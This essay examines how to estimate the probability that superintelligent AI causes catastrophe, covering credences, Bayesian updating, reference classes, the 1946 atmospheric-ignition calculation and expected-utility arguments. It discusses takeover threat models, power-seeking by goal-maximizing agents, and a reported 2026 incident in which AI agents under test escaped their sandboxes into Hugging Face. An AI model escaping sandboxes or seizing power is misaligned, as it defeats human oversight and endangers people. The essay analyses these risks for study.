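# Estimating the Risks of Superintelligent AI Before It Exists: Methods and Objections

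## What is being estimated and what a probability means here

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one, but people still make claims about how one would behave, and some of them estimate the probability that building one would end in catastrophe. This estimate is called "p(doom)", short for "probability of doom". AI researchers used the term among themselves for years before the press picked it up in 2023.

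Informed people disagree enormously about this number. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (work on making AI systems act as people intend) at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10% (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). A month later Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, was quoted from a podcast as saying "More than 50% that we don't have a decade" (Gioino, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, 2026). His co-author Eliezer Yudkowsky once told a journalist 99.5%, according to DT Next's *DoomsdAI*. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on the neural networks behind today's AI, gave a figure below 0.01% in April 2024. He was still not worried "at all" about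 AI wiping out humanity in 2026 (Forlini, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, 2026).

Some of this spread is disagreement about the world. Some of it comes from people answering different questions.

### Which event, by when, and on what condition

Failure here means that the system causes human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. Few of the quoted figures use exactly that definition. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that "doom" is a catch-all, and reports both Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% for human extinction and the 25% that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives for things going "really, really badly". Amodei's outcome could leave most people alive, so readers can't tell from these figures which man is more worried. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, avoids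 this problem by defining his event at the start as extinction caused by AI only. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, use a broader definition of "existential risk" that includes extinction, permanent disempowerment and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove, but excludes disasters from which humanity could recover.

The effect of the choice of event is clearest when one person estimates the chances of several. In 2023 Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who later ran safety work at the US government's main AI agency, estimated about a 50% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about a 20% chance of an AI takeover. Lists of p(doom) figures tend to use the 50%. Retellings can also change the event. NDTV Profit's *Sounding the Alarm* (2026) paraphrases Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, as telling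 a conference in October 2026 that advanced AI carried a one-in-three chance of extinction "or a catastrophic derailment of civilisation". RadarOnline's *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (2026) omits the derailment and adds a ten-year deadline.

A risk estimate also needs a deadline. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, insists that forecasters define the event in measurable terms and set a date. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, notes that "set a deadline and wait" is not wholly satisfactory when the event is everyone's death. If the risk were a constant 10% per decade, it would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, over fifty years and 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, over a century. Someone who held this view could honestly quote 10%, 41% or 65%, depending on the period. A constant rate is a crude assumption, since the danger is presumably concentrated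 around the years in which someone first builds the system.

Then there is the condition. The conditional probability of failure given that someone builds a superintelligence, written P(F | B), is the probability that both things happen divided by the probability that someone builds it:

P(F | B) = P(F and B) / P(B)

Take a person who thinks that failure has a 20% chance if someone builds the system, and that there is a 50% chance of someone building it by the deadline. Picture a hundred equally likely futures. Fifty of them contain a superintelligence, and a fifth of those fifty end in failure, which makes ten:

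P(F and B) = P(B) × P(F | B) = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10

So people who say "20%" and "10%" can hold the same opinion. The 10% covers only this route and leaves out, for example, a plague that terrorists engineer with the help of a weaker AI system. Anyone who wants a total for AI has to add such routes separately. The 10% is also correct only if the 20% excludes failures after the deadline.

More important for policy, two people can also give the same 10% estimate for very different reasons. One is sure that someone will build the system and thinks it would then have a 10% chance of failure. The other thinks failure is 90% likely if anyone builds it, but sees only a one in nine chance that anyone will. The first will want to spend money on making the system safe, and the second on preventing anyone from building it.

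Quoted figures often leave out the condition that someone builds superintelligence. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts about 50% on everyone dying "because of the development of smarter-than-human AI systems", with no condition attached. On X later that month, he gave 50% as the chance if someone creates superintelligence. The two figures match only if he regards its creation as close to certain. Soares has also given both kinds of estimate. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Yudkowsky claim that a superintelligence built with today's methods would almost certainly end human life. His "more than 50%" within a decade is unconditional. If he has superintelligence in mind as the cause, he must also think it more likely than not that someone will build it within the decade.

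A probability can be conditional on how people build the system as well as on whether they build it. In lectures in 2026, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at something like a coin flip if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He hopes they will do better, but he thinks the risk remains exceptionally high even with realistic policy responses (Christiano 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). Definitions of "superintelligence" also vary. Business Today's *'AI could end humanity in...'* defines it as AI that outperforms humans across nearly all cognitive tasks, without requiring a wide margin. A weaker definition makes the condition easier to meet and presumably lowers the conditional risk.

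The disagreement remains however carefully the terms are defined. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems do the forecasting. They put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people by 2050 below 5%. Extinction would also kill that many people, and Hubinger's decade ends well before 2050, so to be consistent, anyone who accepts that forecast must put the chance of extinction within his decade below 5% too. Hubinger puts it above 10%.

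### What kind of number it is

People use the word "probability" for at least three things. A frequency is the share of similar past cases in which an event happened, such as the share of flights that ended in a crash. A physical chance is a property of the physical set-up, regardless of what anyone believes about it. For example, a carbon-14 atom has an even chance of decaying within about 5,700 years. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. These can have different values for the same event. Once a fair coin has landed under someone's hand, the physical chance that it is heads is either 0 or 1, because the result is settled. But half of all such tosses have landed heads, and an onlooker's credence in heads is still 0.5.

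Every p(doom) is a credence, because there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a frequency, and nobody knows how to calculate a physical chance for the event, if it has one. The people who give these figures generally admit this. Turner called his one in three an intuitive assessment, not the output of a formal model. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* explains that Hubinger was giving his personal view, not Anthropic's. He added that the risk from today's models is low. Hinton agreed on the BBC that a 10% chance of all humans dying within a decade was not unreasonable. He also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", in the same interview, which is quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

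Listeners may understand a stated probability differently from the speaker. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, complains that when a company's head of alignment says 10%, most non-technical people take it for an expert estimate, although nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a track record of predicting one. Axios compares the situation to Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe before takeoff. The comparison conveys how large the risk is but is misleading about the basis for the number, since aircraft engineers can draw on data from millions of flights.

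A probability that is only a credence still has content, because it commits its holder to certain bets. Someone with a credence of 10% in an event should think 10 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens. Extinction is hard to bet on because no winner will be around to collect, but a loan avoids this problem. Someone who puts 50% on extinction within ten years, and who ignores interest, should regard $100 now as a fair exchange for a promise to repay $200 in ten years if anyone is left to receive it. At a credence of 10%, the fair repayment is about $111. Soares comes close to living by such terms. He told the podcast that he does not save for retirement and has paid nothing into his account for a decade. Conduct is only rough evidence of a credence, though, since it also depends on what a person wants the money for.

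A person's credences also have to be consistent with each other. Suppose a man gives 10% to extinction by 2036 and 95% to no extinction by 2036. He should then be willing to pay 10 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if extinction happens by 2036, and 95 cents for one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. If he buys both, he spends $1.05 and gets back a dollar whatever happens. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed this argument separately in the 1920s and 1930s, and it is still a standard reason for thinking that credences should obey the laws of probability. Those laws rule out giving extinction a higher probability than "extinction or loss of control", or giving extinction within ten years a higher probability than extinction within fifty. They don't determine which number to start from, so Yudkowsky at 99.5% and LeCun at 0.01% can both be consistent.

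### How evidence should change it

Consistency has a further consequence, which concerns how credences should change. Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Say the neighbours spend about ten weeks of the year away, so the chance that they are travelling on an ordinary day is roughly 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. A parcel has now sat on their doorstep for three days. Perhaps that would happen 60% of the time if they were away and 5% of the time if they were at home, a likelihood ratio of 12. Multiplying the original odds by 12 gives 12 to 4, which is a probability of 75%. A visitor who believed that the neighbours hardly ever travel, and started at 1%, would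 reach only 11% from the same parcel and the same ratio.

Estimates of AI risk can stay far apart for the same reason. Moving from 1% (odds of 1 to 99) to 90% (odds of 9 to 1) takes evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 891, and people disagree about the ratios as well as the starting points. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Christiano thinks the episode unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would. LeCun blames leaky, "horribly designed" sandboxes, the sealed-off environments that should have contained the agents, and says the agents did exactly what people had asked. On his reading, such an incident is about as likely whether or not a future superintelligence would be dangerous, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the incident should barely change anyone's estimate.

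### Three questions, and where an answer could come from

Arguments about superintelligence often mix three questions that need separate answers: what properties the system would have, how probable failure is, and whether that probability should be expressed as a number at all.

The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus concedes much of the first of these. He writes in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) that machines are not superintelligent yet but presumably will be. Even if they also wanted to take over, which he doubts, he thinks someone would still have to explain how motive and superintelligence together lead to the death of every human being, and he has never seen anyone do it well. Soares thinks he owes no such explanation. He compares it to playing the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, where he would be sure of losing without knowing which piece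 would deliver checkmate. That is a fair reply to a demand for the exact sequence of moves, but a weaker one to the doubt that the contest resembles chess, where the two sides start with equal forces and strong players have a long record of beating weak ones.

In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that these probabilities, unlike almost every other quantitative forecast that policymakers meet, do not come from a validated model or method. They may well be right, but unreliable estimates would not show that the risk is small, any more than the lack of a good thermometer shows that a patient has no fever. The same distinction between the risk and its estimate explains why Hinton could, without contradicting himself, give a probability on the BBC and immediately doubt that anyone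 has a method for finding it.

An estimate can come from past cases, theory or judgement. Past cases supply a frequency once someone has chosen a reference class, the set of cases to which the new one is compared. The optimists in the Los Angeles Times do this informally when they recall nuclear power, the population explosion and the Y2K bug, and observe that people fixed the problems as they emerged. The theoretical method is to work out how a superintelligence would behave from a model of what agents with goals do, or of what training produces. Soares and Yudkowsky argue largely this way in their book. In the third method, a knowledgeable person weighs everything and names a figure without an explicit model, as Turner did. That person can also take other people's judgements into account. In June 2024, for example, Hinton said his own impression was above 50% but his all-things-considered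 view was 10–20%. The other two methods also require judgement, because somebody has to decide which past cases are similar enough to count and whether a theory's assumptions would hold for a real machine.

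## Whether a lack of precedent rules out an estimate

No superintelligence has existed, and some critics think this alone makes p(doom) meaningless. Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a more careful objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They consider past cases, theory and judgement, and argue that none of them can support an estimate of the risk of extinction from AI.

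Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about past cases concerns the choice of reference class. Car insurers can compare a driver with others in the same city or of the same age, and different sensible choices might change the estimated risk by only 20%. The choice is harder for political events, such as Philip Tetlock's example of Greece's possible exit from the euro. As of 2015 no country had ever left the currency, but a forecaster could still treat the case as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the choice far harder for human extinction from AI. People have compared it with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people, but Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these cases holds any information about whether people can build a superintelligence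 or would lose control of it.

A theory can make up for a lack of past cases, as it does for asteroid impacts. Nobody has recorded an impact large enough to threaten civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. They can then use physics and data from nuclear tests to work out the energy needed to throw up enough dust to ruin the world's harvests. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore accept that forecasters can credibly estimate the risk of an unprecedented event. They object that estimates of AI risk have neither past cases nor such a theory behind them, and that a forecaster who relies on judgement still needs one or the other to base it on.

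### How far the choice of cases moves the number

In the eighteenth century the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a rule for estimating the chance of an event that has not yet happened in n trials. Treat every value of its unknown frequency p, from 0 to 1, as equally likely at the start. If the true frequency were p, the chance of n misses in a row would be (1 − p)ⁿ, so after n misses each value of p keeps a weight proportional to that. The weighted average of p is the probability for the next trial:

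∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp / ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. If the event has happened s times in n trials, the same steps give (s + 1)/(n + 2), which is called the rule of succession.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander offers two sets of past cases to use as trials for AI in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The first is the hundred or so major inventions since agriculture, none of which killed everyone. Laplace's rule of succession then gives a chance of 1/102, or about 1%, that the next one will. The second is the dozen or so times a species in the human line gave rise to a more intelligent one. Alexander says the newcomer wiped out its predecessor every time, so the rule gives a 13/14 chance, or about 93%, that it would happen again. If no past case is similar enough to count, the rule gives 1/2.

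Both classes have serious problems. Most of the inventions had no means of killing everyone, and hardly any could act without a person using them. The list also couldn't include an invention that killed everyone, because nobody would be left to compile it. The second class rests on doubtful palaeontology. *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* seem to have lived alongside each other in East Africa for several hundred thousand years, and in other cases one species may have evolved into the next. Alexander doesn't believe either figure. He uses them to illustrate what people on the forum LessWrong call "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's comparison with one of its own. He argues that anyone who uses a base rate should justify choosing it over the alternatives.

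The 50% estimate is no safer, although Alexander defends something like it. He says someone who has no idea whether "bloxors are greeblic" should give the claim a probability of 50%. But a person might know just as little about three outcomes: AI kills everyone, AI takes permanent control and leaves people alive, or people stay in control. Giving each outcome 50% adds up to 150%, and the total can't exceed 100%. An even split gives extinction 33%, or 10% if the person distinguishes nine ways of surviving instead of two. The supposedly neutral starting point therefore depends on how many outcomes the person distinguishes.

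### Why ordinary probabilities have the same problem

The reference class problem also affects ordinary probabilities. The philosopher Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that all the main accounts of probability have some version of it. Suppose a sixty-year-old man smokes and runs marathons. Sixty-year-olds die within the year at one rate, smokers of that age at a higher rate and marathon runners at a lower one, and he belongs to all three groups. Narrowing the group to people exactly like him leaves only the man himself. Using credences instead of frequencies does not remove the problem. An insurer will have one credence that he dies given that he smokes and another given that he runs, and these can both be consistent with everything else the insurer believes.

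Hájek's remedy is to treat every probability as conditional. The chance that a particular man dies is incomplete until someone adds a condition, such as that he smokes, and it can then have a definite value. Hájek concedes that this doesn't solve the practical problem, since an insurer still has to decide which condition to base the premium on.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the lack of a reference class is "a matter of degree, not kind", so they can't dismiss AI estimates merely because somebody had to choose a comparison. But the difference in degree is large: two sensible classes for a driver might give answers a fifth apart, while Alexander's two classes for AI give answers that differ by a factor of more than ninety. Insurers also benefit from covering many drivers. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, argue that statistical methods can reduce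 the problem for someone who makes many individual predictions at once, but cannot solve it for one individual taken alone. An insurer who is wrong about one driver can still be right about the average of a million, but an estimate for the first superintelligence concerns a single case.

### Past cases against causes

Much of the modern argument about AI risk goes back to a disagreement over how to handle a lack of precedent. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints blog posts from late 2008 in which the two argued about whether an AI could improve itself so quickly that it would overtake the rest of the world. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, approached the question through history. He imagined a company called UberTool, which uses its tools to improve its tools until it is ready to dominate most industries, and asked what it would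 take to convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working.

The nearest real case Hanson could find was Douglas Engelbart's team. In 1962 Engelbart, an American engineer, saw that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and he assembled a team to do it. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext in a single demonstration. Hanson thought that if any group was ever in a position to pull ahead of everyone else by improving its own tools, it was this one. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson explained that a few key insights are never enough, because useful tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

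Yudkowsky asked in reply what distinguished Engelbart from the two earlier occasions on which something really had taken over the world. By these he meant the first living things and, much later, human brains, not farming or industry. His own answer was recursivity, his term for how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of improvement. The mouse made Engelbart's programmers somewhat more productive but did not change their brains, he argued, whereas an AI that redesigns itself improves its own designer. Hanson answered that he could not see why AIs would have more of a cumulative advantage than human teams with good tools.

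Applying the rule of succession to their examples shows how little history there is to go on. Engelbart's case alone, with no takeover in one trial, gives 1/3. Yudkowsky's two takeovers in two trials give 3/4. Pooling them gives 3/5. All three estimates are still close to the 1/2 that the rule gives with no cases.

The examples reflect a difference in method. Hanson trusts regularities that have held across many known cases, such as economists' findings about economic growth and the spread of innovations. Yudkowsky thinks such regularities are a poor guide once the underlying causes change, and that one then has to reason about the new causes directly, even if the conclusions are rough. Hanson's method is more disciplined, because people can check his regularities against data, whereas nobody in 2008 could check a story about a self-improving machine. But his method also needs a causal claim,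 because choosing a reference class means taking a view about which causes matter. Engelbart's failure is a good guide to AI only if the need for thousands of small insights from a large community would hold an AI back as well.

### Two predictions about bombs

Assuming five thousand years of recorded history, Laplace used his rule to calculate odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise the next day. But he added that someone who knew what makes the sun rise should be far more confident than that. The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that knowledge of a mechanism, learned from familiar cases, can apply to a case nobody has seen.

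The makers of the atomic bomb had to rely on such knowledge. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the heat of a nuclear explosion would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing energy that would heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction around the planet. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, as saying it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than run that risk. The project had no useful reference class, because the millions of shells and bombs that had gone off in air without igniting it had come nowhere near the temperatures in question.

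Emil Konopinski, a physicist at Los Alamos, worked the problem out before the first test in July 1945. His colleague Hans Bethe, quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*, recalled that Konopinski had shown igniting the atmosphere to be "incredibly impossible". Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the argument in August 1946. It is based on the fact that the fire can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy.

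They began with the gain. Nitrogen was the main danger, because the nuclei of oxygen and the other common gases in air are much more stable. Nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists adopted a policy of making the most dangerous assumption wherever they were unsure. They treated the nuclei as targets with an area of 2 barns (2 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres), which amounts to assuming that every time two nuclei touch, they react. They also assumed that each reaction releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the highest plausible figure. Air contains about 4 × 10¹⁹ nitrogen nuclei per cubic centimetre, and the energy gained per nucleus then comes to

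gain = 0.42 × √T MeV per microsecond

where T is the temperature, also in MeV. At T = 10, which is more than a hundred billion degrees, the gain is about 1.3 MeV per microsecond.

The air loses energy because hot nuclei pass energy to the electrons around them, which emit it as radiation, and air is largely transparent to that radiation. At every temperature that Konopinski and his colleagues considered, the loss was greater than the gain. The ratio of loss to gain, which they called the safety factor, shrank as the air got hotter, falling to about 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV.

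That margin is uncomfortably thin, so it matters that no bomb could heat a large enough volume of air to such temperatures. To keep the reaction going, a bomb would have to heat a ball of air with a radius of about 57 metres. Heating that much air to 10 MeV would take more than a thousand tonnes of fissile material, even if all of it fissioned and all the energy went into the air. The 1945 test device contained about six kilograms of plutonium. The electrons would also lose still more energy in so large a ball of hot air, because they would collide with the radiation on its way out.

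Konopinski, Marvin and Teller allowed for the distant possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way, and did not claim a proof. They wanted further work because the argument was complex and the experimental basis poor. Their calculation gives a ratio of energy losses to gains, not a probability, although a figure of three in a million has circulated for decades. Turning the ratio into a probability would require a further judgement about how likely the calculation was to be wrong.

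The physicists who calculated that a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere were right, as far as anyone can tell. The atmosphere's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, since nobody would be alive to report the opposite result. Better evidence came in 1979, when Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, two physicists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, reanalyzed the problem with improved physics. They found that air could not sustain the reaction. The oceans could sustain it only if they contained about twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as they do and someone set off a bomb of twenty million megatons in them.

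Physicists at Los Alamos, where Konopinski had done his calculation, got a different prediction badly wrong. The Castle Bravo test at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954 was the first American test of a hydrogen bomb with solid fuel, a compound of lithium and deuterium. The designers expected around 5 or 6 megatons and got 15. About 40% of the lithium was the isotope lithium-6, which neutrons convert into tritium, and tritium fuses readily with deuterium. The designers had included this reaction, but they had treated the rest of the lithium, the heavier isotope lithium-7, as more or less inert. The very fast neutrons in the explosion also broke up lithium-7, which produced extra tritium and left neutrons to cause further reactions. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died later that year.

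Neither prediction had a precedent, and the general physics was sound in both, but the physicists had different aims. The Castle Bravo designers added up the reactions they knew about to get a best estimate, so any reaction they missed made the estimate wrong. Konopinski and his colleagues asked whether the answer would still be "no" if every uncertain quantity took its worst value. This protected them against wrong numbers but not against a process they had never thought of. They looked for such processes too, and considered, for example, whether hydrogen in clouds of steam above a heated ocean would add to the danger. Still, a physicist in 1946 with the habits of the Bravo team could have overlooked one, and choosing the 2-barn figure carefully would not have revealed it.

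### Predicting the winner without the moves

Yudkowsky and Soares claim to know something about superintelligence that does not depend on such detail. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, repeats Soares's point about Magnus Carlsen using the chess program Stockfish. An ordinary player can't predict Stockfish's moves, since anyone who could would have to play at least as well as it does, but can be confident that it will win. They think a superintelligence acting in the real world would be similar, in that greater intelligence would make its actions harder to predict but its success in achieving its aims easier to predict.

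This answers people who think that an outcome is unpredictable if the route to it is. It is a much weaker answer to Narayanan and Kapoor, because chess has a superb reference class. Players' ratings summarise the results of their past games, and the standard formula converts a gap of d rating points into an expected score, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

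The best chess programs are rated roughly 800 Elo points above the best humans, which gives them an expected score of 1/(1 + 0.01), or 99%. Confidence in Stockfish rests on an enormous record of games, many of them between programs and people, but nobody has a rating for a superintelligence against humanity.

Chess also has fixed rules that both players know, and they leave plenty of room for skill. Skill matters less in some other contests. A careful child can draw against any opponent at noughts and crosses, however intelligent. Intelligence is nearly useless at roulette, and a chess program that starts with only its king cannot win. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that the real world resembles chess more than noughts and crosses, because it is vastly more complicated than either and so offers more moves that a weaker player would never think of. That seems plausible for science and persuasion,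 but less so where progress has to wait for slow physical experiments or where one side starts with all the factories. The reply is still a claim about how intelligence produces power in the world, which the chess example doesn't establish.

The other difference is that Stockfish's goal is known, because its programmers built it to win. The argument about superintelligence implies only that the system will reach whatever outcome it is steered towards. If that outcome were a flourishing human population, the same argument would be reassuring. To predict extinction, Yudkowsky and Soares need a separate argument about which goals the system would have.

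### What follows from not knowing

Tyler Cowen, also an economist at George Mason University, draws a different conclusion from the lack of precedent. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), he points out that nobody at the start of the printing press or of fossil fuels had much idea of what they would bring, and that nobody can foresee the results of AI either. He recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario, including extinction, is pretty unlikely. He also thinks clever people talk themselves into pessimism because destruction is easy to describe and it is hard to describe how a transformed society would work, so the longer they argue, the gloomier they get. Cowen still supports work on alignment and has helped to fund some.

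Alexander's post replies to Cowen, whom he accuses of the "safe uncertainty fallacy", the inference that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He imagines that astronomers have just spotted an alien starship, a hundred miles long, on its way to Earth. There is no base rate for such visits. The aliens might want to trade, study humans, convert them or settle on Venus, but he argues that thinking of more harmless motives doesn't reduce the danger. A lack of proof of danger isn't reassuring either. Alexander recalls that early in the coronavirus outbreak, doctors announced there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, though there was also no evidence that it couldn't.

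Cowen's argument is about specific scenarios, but extinction could happen in many of them. If there were a hundred equally likely futures, each described in detail, and thirty ended in extinction, each future would have a probability of only 1%, but extinction would have a probability of 30%. A low probability for each scenario therefore doesn't limit the total. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Soares's chess player expects to lose without expecting any particular sequence of moves.

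Still, Alexander is a little unfair to Cowen, who never says that everything will be fine. Cowen imagines a critic asking whether he would board a plane without knowing whether it could land, and answers that nobody can stay on the ground. He argues that the long period of calm in which most living Americans grew up is ending with or without AI, and that it is better to get something in return. This is an argument about what to do, and it might hold even if the risk were considerable. But he also calls existential risk from AI a "distant possibility", which is an estimate that his agnosticism does not justify. Cowen (2023), in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, says that the worriers need to make a more convincing case, but the same is true of anyone who claims that the risk is remote.

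Pessimists sometimes make the opposite mistake. *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well*, a post on LessWrong, distinguishes activities that succeed by default from those that fail by default. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most mental work.) A modern airliner crashes only if several things go wrong at once, while a new computer program usually fails on its first run. When failure is the default, ignorance is a bad sign. For example, if the security engineers don't understand a system, it is probably insecure. The post sketches how someone whose model of AI gives a 99% chance of doom might allow for errors in the model and still end at 90%, because most surprises would make matters worse.

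A commenter objected that classing AI as an activity that fails by default requires a model of how it would fail, and that this model was itself in dispute. The author agreed that a model was needed but said the post was not meant to supply one. So the post usefully shows that a pessimist can be uncertain without becoming an optimist, but it gives an undecided reader no reason to start as a pessimist.

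Someone who is unsure which of several models is right should usually estimate a risk somewhere between the models' extremes. A person who gives equal weight to a model in which the risk is 90% and another in which it is 1% should put the overall risk at 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.01, or 45.5%. That is about half the estimate of someone certain of the first model, and about 45 times the estimate of someone certain of the second. The result depends on the equal weights, which the person would have to justify.

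### A mechanism one can calculate with

A commenter under another LessWrong post, *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the*, gave a better reply to Cowen than the starship, arguing that an engineer can tell that a particular reactor design might melt down without knowing what nuclear power will do to the world over the next century. The commenter is right, and the engineer's judgment depends on knowing how fast the fuel produces heat, how fast the coolant carries it away, and what happens if a pump stops.

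Arguments for AI doom describe a mechanism: training gives a system goals that its developers did not intend, and the system is capable enough to pursue them against human opposition. But the arguments lack quantities like the 2 barns and the 17.7 MeV. Narayanan and Kapoor mention attempts to estimate how much computing a human-level AI would need from the number of computations in a human brain. Those attempts produce figures, but they rest on far shakier assumptions than the astronomers' and don't address whether people could control such an AI. AI companies don't claim to have the missing theory. *0. Introduction*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay that treats Cowen's agnosticism as a serious position on method, quotes Anthropic as finding it very difficult to predict the behaviour of even near-future AI systems, and harder still to predict the safety of later ones from first principles.

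Konopinski could make up for missing data by putting the worst value into every uncertain step and still conclude that a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. This method doesn't work for superintelligence. Assuming the worst about its goals, its abilities and the people trying to control it makes failure certain, while assuming the best puts the risk close to zero. An estimate without precedent can be as good as the one from 1946, but only if somebody understands the mechanism well enough to calculate with it and to show that the answer holds across reasonable values of the unknown quantities.

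## Deriving behaviour from formal models of rational agents

With no superintelligence to study, some theorists start from the mathematics of rational choice. They argue first that a sufficiently capable system will act as an expected utility maximizer, an agent that picks the option with the highest probability-weighted value by its own goals. Second, such an agent will seek power for almost any goals it might have. Third, a superintelligence that seeks power will eventually take it from humanity permanently.

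### From consistent choices to a utility function

The first step goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who in the 1940s studied preferences between lotteries, options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. They assumed that an agent's preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
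- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: an agent that prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C, and the same holds at any other odds.

They proved that an agent whose preferences meet all four conditions behaves as if it had assigned every outcome a number, called its utility, and always chose the lottery with the highest expected utility. Continuity makes it possible to assign these numbers. For example, if the best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst has a utility of 0, then an outcome that the agent finds exactly as good as a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst has a utility of 0.7.

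The usual argument for expecting a superintelligence to meet these conditions is that an agent that breaks them can lose money for nothing, through a series of trades that philosophers call a money pump. Suppose that software leasing vans for a company prefers a Ford to a Renault, a Renault to a Fiat and a Fiat to a Ford, and will pay $100 to swap a van for one it prefers. It starts with the Ford. A dealer offers the Fiat for $100, then the Renault for another $100, then the Ford for another $100. The software accepts each time, so the company ends up with the van it started with and $300 less, and the dealer can begin again.

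Yudkowsky and others infer that any system put through enough training, or enough competition with other systems, should look like an expected utility maximizer, because both processes penalise choices that guarantee a loss. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reports this argument and doubts it, but adopts its conclusion as a working assumption.

People in AI safety often cite theorems that supposedly show that an agent who can't be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to choose a strategy that does worse than another available one, whatever happens. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that no such theorem exists. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof derives a utility function from the four conditions and contains nothing about losses, so anyone making the argument has to show separately that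 violating each condition leads to losses.

Completeness is the axiom that is hard to defend. Suppose the leasing software now has no circular preferences but can't compare a van with a cargo bike. It prefers neither, even with a $50 discount on the van. No utility function fits these preferences, because the bike would need the same utility as both the full-price van and the better, discounted one. A dealer might try to exploit this by swapping the discounted van for the bike and then the bike for the full-price van, leaving the software $50 worse off. But the software can avoid this loss by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already given up. It would then refuse the full-price van after giving up the discounted one, and it still wouldn't be an expected utility maximizer.

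One commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* thought Thornley needed a more compelling case against completeness and against other ways of showing that such agents can be exploited. Another, quoted in a copy of the same discussion, thought his definition of a coherence theorem was too narrow, because Yudkowsky claims only that an agent that avoids harming itself in some particular sense can be viewed as having some corresponding kind of consistency. Under that looser definition, coherence theorems do exist, but they support weaker conclusions about a superintelligence, because those conclusions depend on which kinds of self-harm it avoids.

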